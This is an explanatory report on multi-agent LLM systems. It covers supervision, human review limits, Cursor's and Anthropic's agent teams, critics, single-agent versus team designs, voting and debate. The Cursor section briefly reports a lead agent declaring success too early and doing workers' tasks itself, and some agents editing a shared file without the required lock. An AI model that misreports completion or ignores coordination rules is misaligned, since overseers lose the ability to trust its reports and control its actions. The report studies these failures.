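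Checking too strictly during the work can also be a mistake. Cursor at first required completely correct code before every commit (a saved change to the shared program). Even a typo could halt the whole system, because many agents would rush to fix it and get in each other's way. Cursor now tolerates a small, steady number of errors while the agents work. Lin suggests having an agent regularly copy the program and repair the copy before release. Tolerating errors suits software that nobody uses yet, but it would be a poor approach to payments or emails, which no one can take back.

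For long jobs, *The Ineliminable Anchor* offers a way to decide how many steps the agents may take between checks. Suppose each step is correct with a probability of at least *p*, provided the earlier ones were correct. The chance that *L* steps in a row are all correct is then at least $p^L$. To keep it at or above a target τ, the longest run allowed is

$$L^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

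where the brackets mean rounding down. With steps that are 95% reliable and a target of 50%, a check is due after 13 steps. With a target of 90%, it is due after two. Actions that nobody can reverse need a check first, whatever the formula gives.

After checking the work, the supervisor can release it, return it or stop. *ORBITER* (2026), a system that decides which delivery to make next, lets its critic approve a proposal, reject it or ask for another observation. The critic can't propose its own answer, and it can approve only proposals that cite evidence and address the strongest alternative. The system may collect only a limited amount of evidence, so the exchange can't continue indefinitely.

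### How much one reviewer can read

Suppose that twelve agents each deliver two outputs an hour and a person needs five minutes to review each one. Every hour then brings

$$12 \times 2 \times 5 = 120$$

minutes of reading. The reviewer gets through half of it, and after an eight-hour day 96 outputs are waiting, which is another full day's work. The most this reviewer can keep up with is six agents, and only without breaks. If a quarter of all reviews send the work back, and the corrected versions arrive on top of the new outputs, each output needs 1.33 reviews on average. The limit then falls to four agents.

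Large companies already produce changes at much higher rates than this arithmetic assumes. Lee (2026), in *The Gaps Agent-Scale Engineering Just Exposed*, cites Anthropic's figures showing that it merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September 2026. Reading 30,000 changes at five minutes each would take more than 300 people a full working day.

One response is to read a sample. If the reviewer in the example reads 12 of the 24 outputs at random, about half of the errors get through, which may be acceptable if mistakes do little harm. A random sample also shows how often the agents are wrong, a figure the ranking rule depends on.

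Another option is to check outputs in tiers. *My Robot Army* (Bronsdon, 2026) recommends running cheap automatic checks first, then a review by a model from a different family, so that a person handles only exceptions and judgement calls. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) describes having agents sort the queue of proposed changes to his projects. If the earlier tiers cleared three-quarters of the 24 outputs, the remaining six would take the reviewer half an hour. But the reviewer would then see only the problems that the earlier tiers flagged.

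The remaining choice is to run fewer agents. Work that nobody has reviewed may not be usable, and Lee points out that finishing a task in 20 minutes has limited value if the result then waits three days for review.

### People as supervisors

The calculation above assumes that a reviewer gives the fortieth output as much attention as the first. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when agents produce more than people can examine. Reviewers start to trust the output too much, tire of repeated requests and approve them by reflex, and may eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work. This can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

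Much of this evidence comes from older kinds of automation. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites studies in which oversight got worse when one operator monitored several agents, vehicles or robots under time pressure. It also warns that explanations can increase over-reliance, particularly if they take effort to follow or merely make an answer sound more plausible. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

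There is little direct evidence about people who supervise agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) studied 17 software developers, 12 of them at the same company. The developers delegated fairly small tasks that were easy to review afterwards. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 13 people at a research laboratory correct an agent team's plan as well as its results. The plan appeared as a diagram of tasks, and participants tended to mix editing it directly with commenting on selected parts. Correcting a bad plan early saves the agents from carrying it out, but following every step takes the supervisor's attention.

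In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026), a developer, describes his own experience of running agents. He used to copy messages between them by hand and try to remember which agent was changing which part of the code. Now each project has an orchestrator that builds nothing itself and opens a separate conversation for each piece of work. For a while, a coloured mark showed whether a conversation was ready for his decision, needed information from him or was stuck. In two weeks, the agents made more commits to one of his programs than he had made in five years, and he describes himself as the bottleneck.

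People still step in often. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* cites a study from late 2025 in which 68% of agents in business use took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Agents have improved a great deal since, so that share may well be lower now.

### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's research system is one of the best-known centralised teams. The lead agent plans the research and saves the plan outside its context window so that it isn't lost during a long job. It then starts several workers in parallel, each with its own searches. When they return their results, the lead decides whether it has enough information or needs another round. Once it has enough, it writes the answer.

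With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers, the system did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal research test. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the companies among its workers and found the answer, while the single agent searched them one after another and failed.

The team also used far more computation. A single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the differences in performance. A good part of the 90.2% improvement may therefore come from reading more rather than from having a supervisor.

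The lead also needed written rules to supervise it. Early versions started as many as 50 workers for a simple question, so Anthropic added guidelines to the lead's instructions, such as using one agent with three to ten tool calls to find a fact and more than ten workers for complex research. When Anthropic published the post, the lead still had to wait for each group of workers to finish and couldn't redirect them while they ran, so one slow worker could hold up everything. Anthropic considered the design a poor fit for jobs with many dependencies between agents, including most programming.

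### Cursor's coding agents

Cursor nevertheless tried it on programming, at first without a supervisor. According to Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), the first agents all had equal status. Each checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. A lock let only one agent change the file at a time.

Agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and some changed the file without it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because most were waiting. Cursor then replaced the lock with a rule that rejected a change only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none of them took responsibility for the project as a whole.

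Cursor then gave the agents separate roles. Planners explored the program and created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Over about a week, the agents wrote a web browser with more than a million lines of code. The browser had flaws, and Cursor never meant other people to use it.

More supervision did not always help. Cursor used an agent called the integrator to control quality and resolve conflicts between changes, but removed it because passing the work of several hundred workers through one agent created a bottleneck. In another version, a single lead agent had to plan, assign, review and merge work, and decide when the job was finished. It stopped at random, did the workers' tasks itself and declared success too early. By February 2026 Cursor had also removed the judge, because the agents were following instructions to completion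 reasonably well without it. Cursor kept the planners, which could hand parts of a project to additional planners.

In January Lin said Cursor could drop the integrator because workers handled conflicts themselves. But according to the July 2026 account, when two workers changed the same file, they tended to overwrite the other's change or give up their own. A neutral agent now resolves these conflicts. Unlike the integrator, it deals only with changes that conflict, so the rest don't have to wait for it. AWS's *Multi-agent orchestration*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, also recommends an arbiter that acts only on conflicts and passes those it can't resolve to a person.

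Cursor compared the newer system with the older one by having both rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. Both used the same models and ran for the same time. After four hours, the newer system passed between 73% and 85% of a hidden set of tests, depending on the models, and the older one between 11% and 77%. All the newer system's runs later reached 100%. With Grok 4.5, the older system had more than 70,000 conflicting changes before Cursor paused it, while the newer one had fewer than 1,000 in four hours.

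The least expensive of the newer runs cost $1,339, with Claude Opus 4.8 planning and the cheaper Composer 2.5 doing the work. The most expensive cost $10,565, with GPT-5.5 in both roles. Strong models may therefore matter more for planning than for carrying out the plan.

Lin suspects that much of the improvement came from reviewers that each saw something different, such as the worker's whole history, only its output or only the program. But Cursor also changed the planning instructions, the handling of conflicts and the software that stores the code, so the test can't separate the reviewers' effect from that of the other changes. Both versions had planners, so the test also can't show how a team without planners would have performed.

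### Critics with a veto

The Team of Rivals, a system for financial analysis from the company Isotopes AI, puts more weight on checking. A planner states in advance what a successful result must contain, and the user approves the plan before work starts. Other agents then write code to do the analysis, and critics compare the results with the stated criteria. Any critic can reject work in its own area, and a majority can't overrule the rejection. The critics run on models from different companies than the agents that write the code, to make shared mistakes less likely. Program code, not a model, determines which step comes next.

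Rejected work goes back to the agents that produced it. If they fail repeatedly, or if critics reject the work for conflicting reasons, the system refers it to a person.

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues examined 522 sessions with customers:

| What happened | Sessions |
| :- | -: |
| The critics approved the first attempt | 130 |
| The critics of code and charts sent work back, and a later version succeeded | 344 |
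| A final critic of the overall output sent work back, and a later version succeeded | 7 |
| The critics approved the work but the user rejected it | 41 |

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report a 92.1% success rate, with the other 7.9% of sessions ending in rejection. The rate measures whether users accepted the results, so an error that neither the critics nor the user noticed counts as a success. They also count all 392 sessions without a clean first pass as errors, which gives an error rate of 75%. Nobody established how many of those first attempts were wrong, and they acknowledge that they couldn't measure how often critics reject good work.

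Further attempts used 38.6% of the computing credits in those 392 sessions, which is about 63% of what the first attempts used.

The team succeeded in 18 of 20 runs of the invoice task, which the single agent had got right in six of ten. The single agent did worse when asked to verify its own answer, switching to a wrong answer in three of five runs that had started with the right one. Because the comparison covers only one task and the team took more than twice as long, it provides little evidence about other work or about how the two would compare on equal budgets. Some of the errors the critics caught were simple enough for a few lines of ordinary code to detect, such as missing invoice numbers, dates and totals in an example with nine invoices.

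### When managing more achieved less

In *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025) tested how much the manager itself contributes. They simulated 20 business workflows, such as a marketing campaign and a contract negotiation, with AI workers and simulated human ones. GPT-5 managed each workflow five times in each of three ways. The step-by-step manager reconsidered the situation before each action. The second manager assigned every task at the start and did nothing more. The third, a baseline, had to take actions of a randomly chosen kind.

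| Manager | Goal completion | Keeping to constraints |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Step by step | 0.313 | 0.589 |
| Everything assigned at the start | 0.502 | 0.475 |
| Random actions | 0.135 | 0.432 |

The manager that assigned everything at once achieved more of the goals than the one that kept intervening, and it finished sooner in 16 of the 20 workflows. Workflows under the intervening manager took 46.9 hours on average in the simulation, largely because other tasks had to wait for the simulated people. Masters and colleagues conclude that a manager's interventions can do harm.

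The active manager was better at keeping to constraints such as rules and regulations, especially in work with many documents and audits, where it scored 0.579 against 0.419. All the managers were limited to 100 actions, which may have disadvantaged the one that acted in small steps. GPT-5 is also well behind the models of late 2026, and a stronger manager might intervene more usefully. GPT-5 managed more actively than the older GPT-4.1, breaking tasks into parts 14 times as often, and it completed more of the goals, but the delays and broken constraints remained.

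## The case for one agent with the whole context

If one agent had done all four jobs in the product launch, its decision to drop the reporting feature would have been in its history when it set the price.

People who favour a single agent think that dividing the work causes most of the contradictions a supervisor then has to find. They would rather use fewer agents than add a manager, because the manager would also have an incomplete view. In the experiments by Chacón Sartori and by Zhang and colleagues, the single agent did better than the team, which fits this view. A single agent can still contradict itself, but it has less to reconcile because it can see every earlier decision.

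### Cognition's two principles

The best-known version of the argument comes from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines a team of agents told to copy Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. One agent misreads its part and starts a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. Another makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. A third then has to combine the two.

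Yan thinks sending every agent the original request isn't enough, because the request usually comes out of a long conversation, and the agent that divided the task may have looked at files first. Any detail from that history could change how a worker should interpret its part of the task. So Yan's first principle is that agents should share their full histories, not just messages.

Agents that work in parallel still can't see each other's work, so the bird and the background may end up in different visual styles. This leads to the second principle, that actions carry implicit decisions. An agent that draws a pipe has chosen a style, whether or not it mentions one. A supervisor can ask workers to list their assumptions, but a worker may not recognise such a choice as an assumption.

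*Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems*, a write-up from September 2025, repeats that subagents should see everything the main agent saw. But each agent then has about as much text in its context as a single agent would, so the team loses much of the benefit of separate contexts.

The simplest design that satisfies both principles is one agent that does everything in sequence. Yan accepts that very large tasks will overflow the agent's context window, and suggests having another model compress the history into key details, events and decisions. Cognition trained a small model for this, and Yan warns that the compression is hard to get right. Yan bases all of this on engineering experience and reports no experiment. The Flappy Bird team is a hypothetical example.

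### Why a message cannot add information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give the argument a mathematical form. It uses the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory:

$$I(Y;M) \le I(Y;C)$$

Here *Y* is the correct answer, *C* is the full context and *M* is a message an agent writes from that context. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A message cannot contain more information about the answer than the context it was written from. A summary of a contract may leave out the delivery date, but it can't reveal anything about the date that isn't in the contract.

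The same holds for decisions. Suppose an agent answers a question from a summary. An agent with the whole context could write the same summary, ignore everything else and give the same answer. The best possible answer from the whole context is therefore at least as good as the best from the summary.

This depends on strong assumptions. The message must come from information the single agent also has, so the inequality doesn't cover a worker that opens a document the single agent never reads. The single agent must also make perfect use of its context. Tran and Kiela state their conclusion for a fixed budget of reasoning tokens, but the budget doesn't appear in the inequality.

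Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) explains in *PACE* why the inequality cannot settle the practical question. The inequality describes an ideal reader that extracts everything a text contains, but a real model can get more out of the same text by thinking longer or trying again. Exchanging messages is one way to use that extra computation, and only an experiment can show whether it is a good way.

### The test at equal thinking budgets

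Tran and Kiela compared single agents with teams on multi-hop questions, which require several linked facts, such as naming the river that runs through the birthplace of a novel's author. The questions came from FRAMES and the four-step questions in MuSiQue. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They limited each system's thinking tokens, which exclude the prompt and the final answer. A single agent could use the whole allowance, while a team had to divide it among its members.

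They tried five kinds of team:

- In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps and each worker passed its output to the next.
- In the subtask team, workers solved separate parts in parallel.
- The role team had two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic.
- In the debate team, two agents answered and then criticised each other.
- In the ensemble, several agents answered independently and a judge picked one answer.

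The table gives the average accuracy across the four models and two collections.

| Thinking budget | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
| -: | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
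| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

A budget of 100 tokens is too small for useful reasoning. From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent has the best average score, but at 10,000 three of the teams score almost as well. Those teams use many more thinking tokens, because the budget is only an upper limit and the single agent tends to stop early. With Qwen3 on FRAMES at the largest budget, the single agent and the ensemble both scored 26.3%, but the single agent used an average of 1,307 thinking tokens and the ensemble used 5,571.

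The two designs often succeeded on different questions. On MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, only the single agent was right on 124 questions, only the sequential team on 72, and both on 265. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent, which sometimes helped it find the answer and sometimes led it away from the question.

These tasks are very different from a product launch. Every worker received the full question, and none had documents or search tools, so only reasoning could get lost between agents. The answers were also just a few words long, so they had no parts that could contradict each other. The results support using a single agent for short questions, but they don't show whether one would produce a more consistent contract and schedule.

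### Unequal budgets and reworded questions

The budgets were not truly equal on Gemini, because Google's software treats a requested budget as a guide. When Tran and Kiela requested 10,000 tokens from Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue, the reported usage for the single agent was 1,687 tokens, but the thinking text it returned came to only about 359. The reported number may include reasoning that Google doesn't show. A team makes several calls, so it can get more visible thinking from the same requested budget. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with a budget of 1,000, the sequential team returned about 693 tokens and the single agent about 390.

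Tran and Kiela also tested a single agent whose prompt told it to list ambiguities and compare interpretations before answering. This helped mainly on Gemini, and even there the single agent did not always win. On MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate beat the ordinary single agent at every token budget. With the added prompt, the single agent matched debate at 2,000 tokens (44.9% against 44.8%) but trailed it by 3.0 points at 1,000 and 2.2 points at 10,000. Such small differences are hard to interpret because some of the published confidence intervals don't contain the scores they belong to.

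The wording of the questions also affected the scores, but the single agent stayed ahead of the sequential team with every wording Tran and Kiela tried. After Gemini 2.5 Flash thoroughly rewrote the MuSiQue questions, its single-agent score at 1,000 tokens rose from 33.1% to 35.8%, and the sequential team's rose from 28.7% to 30.8%. Tran and Kiela suspect that the models had memorised the original questions. But memorisation would normally make a rewritten question harder, and the new versions may have been clearer.

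### When the context gets too long

Tran and Kiela tested the assumption of perfect context use by damaging the context. They let Qwen3 think about a MuSiQue question, corrupted its thinking text and had it answer from the result. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still led the sequential team by 24.3% to 21.7%, but at 70% the team led by 22.5% to 20.0%. Masking 70% of the text also put the team slightly ahead. Deleting text gave no clear pattern, with the two almost level at 50% and the single agent ahead again at 70%. When they added irrelevant sentences, the single agent stayed ahead throughout.

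Random words are an artificial kind of damage, though. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, argue that a context becomes harder to use just because it grows. In their model, a single agent's risk of error rises with every step it adds to its history. A fresh agent avoids this, but it starts from a note that may leave something out. If the risk rises in a straight line and each agent handles one step, splitting the job pays when

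$$L > \frac{2(h + \lambda s)}{\lambda k}$$

where *L* is the number of steps, *k* is the number of tokens each step adds, λ is the extra risk per token, *s* is the length of the note and *h* is the loss from each handoff. In one illustration, each step adds 400 tokens, every 1,000 tokens of context raise the risk of error by about half a percentage point, notes are 300 tokens long and a handoff costs about 2%. One agent then does better for up to 21 steps, and a chain of agents does better from the 22nd. If extra context does no harm, λ is zero and the single agent never loses, which is Tran and Kiela's conclusion.

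Anchan and Sen then measured this on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. The model had to keep a running balance through a series of transactions, some of which referred to earlier ones only by an identifier. In the split version, each agent handled five transactions and wrote a note for the next agent.

| Transactions | Single agent: correct final balance | Chain of agents: correct final balance |
| -: | -: | -: |
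| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The single agent made errors on 2.7% of steps while its context was under 2,000 tokens and on 71% once it exceeded 36,000. On the longest ledgers, both systems generated about 10,000 tokens, so writing more does not explain the chain's better results there. On the 20-transaction ledgers, the chain wrote twice as much as the single agent, mostly in notes. The model was weak and had no tools. An agent that could run code might have totalled the whole ledger with a short script.

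The chain had no supervisor. Anchan and Sen point out that a single agent that replaces its own history with a summary does the same thing, so a second agent isn't really necessary. Yan proposed similar compression in 2025. The ledger result therefore supports managing context, and only indirectly supports using a team.

Models can also follow instructions less reliably when the context is long. When Anchan and Sen padded arithmetic problems with irrelevant text, the model's calculations were about as accurate at 63,000 tokens as at 107, but the share of responses without the required answer line rose from zero to 25.5%. *MarkovSim* (2026), a paper on agents that run scientific simulations, describes an engineering agent that lost track of its constraints after repeated trial and error and could then change the model's settings arbitrarily. According to the paper, a team whose agents all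 read one group chat has the same problem, because the chat keeps growing.

### Larger windows and stronger models

If teams help mainly because contexts fill up, they should help less when context windows are larger. *OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this by simulating 50 jobs of 10 to 100 subtasks. With a window of 16,000 tokens, teams scored 0.725 for quality and a single agent scored 0.423. With 128,000 tokens, teams scored 0.859 and the single agent 0.852, and the team did worse in 82% of the individual comparisons. Teams kept a small average lead only because of the jobs with 100 subtasks, where the single agent still had to compress its history many times.

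The simulator lowers quality when an agent compresses information or fails to pass it on. It leaves out the gradual decline that Anchan and Sen measured, so it probably overstates the single agent's quality at large window sizes.

But a larger window doesn't make one agent much faster. Ren and colleagues scored speed by dividing the shortest time possible, given the order of the subtasks, by the time taken. At 128,000 tokens, the teams scored 0.558 and the single agent 0.195. A company that needs an answer today may reasonably accept a few contradictions, or pay someone to fix them.

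Real runs also show that agents benefit from keeping a long history. *EdgeBench* (2026) tests agents on tasks that can last 12 hours. With a context window of one million tokens instead of 200,000, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve, even though it could keep notes in files in both setups. In another comparison, one continuous 12-hour run scored 43.0, while the best of six separate two-hour runs scored 36.1. The six runs shared no information, so this result is weak evidence about teams whose members pass on what they learn.

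On Tran and Kiela's questions, the single agent's lead did not grow with stronger models. With unlimited thinking on MuSiQue, the single agent scored 39.9% and the sequential team 39.6% using Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 49.1% and 48.9% using Gemini 3 Pro. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that teams help less when one agent already does well. However, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that well-tuned teams used computation more efficiently than single-agent methods, and that a design called mixture-of-agents did best.

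### How Cognition changed its advice

Cognition itself now sells a team of agents. *Devin can now Manage Devins* (March 2026) describes a main Devin that assigns parts of a large task to other Devins, resolves conflicts between them and combines their results. Cognition's reason is that an agent loses focus when it handles too much in one session.

In April, Yan revised the 2025 advice in *Multi-Agents* (2026). Yan still opposes having many agents write in parallel, but now recommends letting other agents contribute ideas and criticism while one agent makes the changes. The clearest success is Devin Review, an agent that checks Devin's code. It finds an average of two bugs per pull request (a proposed set of changes), and about 58% of those bugs are severe.

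The reviewer works best when it shares no context with the agent that wrote the code, which seems to conflict with the 2025 rule about sharing full histories. Yan argues that models perform better with a short context, and that a reviewer without the instructions is freer to question them. If a user asked for something insecure, the coding agent may have built it without objecting. An agent with the whole context also has the reasoning that led to its mistake. After the review, the coding agent uses its knowledge of the user's wishes to decide which findings to act on.

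Yan gives no figures for false alarms or for how the same reviewer performs when given the full history. Anchan and Sen also treat the advantage of a fresh checker as plausible but unproven. They propose testing it by giving the same checking prompt to an agent that has just done the work and to one with a clean context.

In another of Cognition's experiments, a cheaper model could call a stronger one for advice. Giving the stronger model the cheaper one's full context still worked reasonably well. The harder problem was that the cheaper model often didn't request advice at the right time or send the right question.

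The managed Devins fit Yan's rule less well, because they work in parallel and each can change code. Early managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they had little context on, and wrote them as if their workers had the same context they did. Workers didn't pass messages back for the rest of the team unless Cognition made them. Yan attributes this to a lack of training in that kind of communication.

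Training may reduce these problems. According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), OpenAI has trained models to work in teams and used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But a proof can be checked, and Yan cautions that most software lacks the simple test of success that big demonstrations tend to have. Yan also considers free negotiation among large numbers of agents mostly a distraction. Cognition has yet to solve the problem of getting one worker's discovery to the others whose work it should change.

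## The case for teams without a manager

Agents can share discoveries without a manager by recording them where the whole team will look. People who favour this approach agree that a team needs coordination, but don't think another language model has to provide it.

The strongest argument for teams without a manager starts with the problems a manager creates. A manager is one more agent that can misread a report, and work piles up while waiting for its attention, which is why Cursor removed its integrator. A fixed rule, such as accepting a change only if every test passes, is easy to apply and works the same way every time. If rules like this can choose between rival answers, spread information, divide the work and check it, a manager has little left to do. The main substitutes developers have tried are voting, debate between peers, shared records, and locks combined with tests.

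### Voting

Suppose five agents answer the same question, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.8^k \, 0.2^{5-k} = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 \approx 0.942$$

A majority vote among five agents, each correct 80% of the time, raises accuracy to 94.2% if their errors are independent. Accuracy stays at 80% if the agents all err on the same questions, because the vote can't correct errors they share.

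Most teams probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose one question in ten misleads every agent, and on the rest each agent errs independently one time in nine. Each agent is still right 80% of the time, but a majority of five is right 89% of the time, and adding agents can't raise that above 90%. Voting can also reduce accuracy. If each agent is right 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a majority of five is right about 32% of the time.

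In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), who work for the agent software company Lyzr, use the same arithmetic to argue that five cheap agents, each with a 5% error rate, can together achieve an error rate of about 0.1%. They justify assuming that the agents' errors are independent mainly by running the agents with different random seeds and sampling settings. That helps with random slips, but not with a misconception the model learned in training. Different models share errors too, as a later section explains.

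### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most impressive result for voting. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). A model that gets 99% of moves right would typically fail within the first few hundred.

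In MAKER, each agent makes a single move. It receives the overall strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and it returns the next move and the new positions. Several agents do this independently for the same step, and a program keeps collecting answers until one has *k* more votes than any other. If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with just one wrong answer, it wins with probability

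$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, so the system solves the whole puzzle about 99.9% of the time. Without voting, it would almost certainly make a mistake somewhere in the million moves. Meyerson and colleagues used *k* = 3 with gpt-4.1-mini, a small and inexpensive model, and the system finished without a mistake.

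The errors weren't fully independent, however. In a trial on 10,000 random steps, two runs never made an error on the same step. But in the full puzzle, the first two answers were both wrong on more steps than chance would explain, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. Errors overlapped most among very long or badly formatted answers, which often came from a model whose reasoning had gone wrong. MAKER therefore discards such answers before counting votes.

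The puzzle suits voting unusually well because each agent received the strategy in its instructions, the steps were known in advance, and every step had one correct answer. A short conventional program can also solve it. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from coming up with one, and their main experiment tested only the first. They also had agents vote on how to divide a problem, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

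### Why a vote cannot join different parts

MAKER's program counts two votes as agreeing only if the answers match exactly. If each agent made several moves before voting, matches would become rarer, and the expected cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves per agent. Two agents will almost never write the same contract word for word. A model could judge whether two contracts mean the same thing, but this wouldn't help with the product launch, because the contract and the schedule are answers to different questions.

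The team could instead vote on each decision separately. Yet even if every voter is consistent, the results may not be:

| | Include the reporting feature? | Deliver by 15 February? | Can the company do both? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority has promised two things but believes the company can't do both. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Voting on complete plans avoids it, but then every voter has to consider the whole job, much as a single agent with the whole context would.

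### When debate helps

In a debate, agents first answer separately, then read each other's answers and reasoning and revise their own. Unlike a vote, this can produce a correct answer that no agent started with. The early results from 2023, summarised in Meiklejohn's *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5* (2026), were encouraging. Du and colleagues found that accuracy rose with more agents and more rounds. In another study, researchers told two debaters to disagree and had a judge decide between them. This raised GPT-3.5's score on deceptive arithmetic questions from 26% to 37%, though GPT-4 on its own scored 51%.

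A fairer test compares debate with a simple vote among the same agents. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) made this comparison in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, using ten teams of three agents with different combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The teams answered common-sense questions, general-knowledge questions from MMLU and school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Below, the left figure is the accuracy of a vote on the agents' first answers, and the right figure is the accuracy of a vote after two rounds of debate.

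| Team | Common sense | General knowledge | Mathematics |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| One of each model | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |

Across all ten teams, debate beat the vote six times on mathematics, three times on general knowledge and never on common sense. One possible reason is that agents can check a calculation step by step, but on common sense questions they mostly have to persuade each other. Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

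Agents changed their answers from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to give up a correct answer when no other agent agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues told the agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers, but this didn't reliably help, and in many cases the number of harmful changes went up.

### Stronger models still conform

All three of those models are small and old, so newer evidence matters more. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) used teams of GPT-5.6 Luna and two smaller models, and gave all three agents the same evidence with one misleading sentence added. After one round of debate, 55 of the 232 teams that had started with the right answer switched to a wrong one, and only 11 of the 232 that had started with a wrong answer corrected themselves. The researchers picked sentences known to mislead Luna, so ordinary evidence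 would probably mislead fewer teams.

Debate should be most useful when agents know different things. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested this with groups of four Claude agents. The evidence all four shared pointed to the wrong option, and only one agent held the fact that pointed to the right one. According to *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary that read the figures off Anthropic's charts, groups running on most models chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time. Groups running on Mythos 5, the strongest model tested, did so about 85% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Better models have closed much of the gap between groups and a fully informed agent, at least on this test.

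Instructions may also help. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) compared telling agents to give their honest answer, even if everyone else disagreed, with telling them to defer to the emerging consensus. Discussion was less useful when agents kept their disagreement to themselves.

Agreement among agents is a poor sign that a debate can stop. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), 51.1% of human groups in which everyone spoke ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2% of the matching agent groups. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) followed 1,963 questions on which agents disagreed at first. After three rounds, the agents all agreed on a wrong answer to 469 (23.9%). The paper proposes a statistical rule that commits to an answer only when the alternatives are sufficiently implausible.

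Larger groups can fail in the opposite way. Thomson Reuters describes a game in which each agent sees a small piece of a flag and the group has to identify it. Sixteen agents could work out that the flag was French, but a group of 64 split between France and Peru and never agreed.

### Cisco's 75% figure

VentureBeat's *AI teams agreed on the wrong answer in 75% of debates* (2026) reports a much higher figure. It comes from debates that Cisco's Outshift division staged between teams of five agents. The article doesn't specify the models, the questions or the number of debates. The only study it links to is MAST, which it cites for a different claim, and Outshift does not appear to have published a study of its own debates.

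Outshift also has a commercial interest in the result. It sponsored the article, which presents four Outshift tools for detecting and preventing such failures. The figure may be correct, but it is weak evidence about debate unless we know how a single agent would have done on the same questions. If the questions were so hard that one agent got 75% of them wrong, debate may have made no difference.

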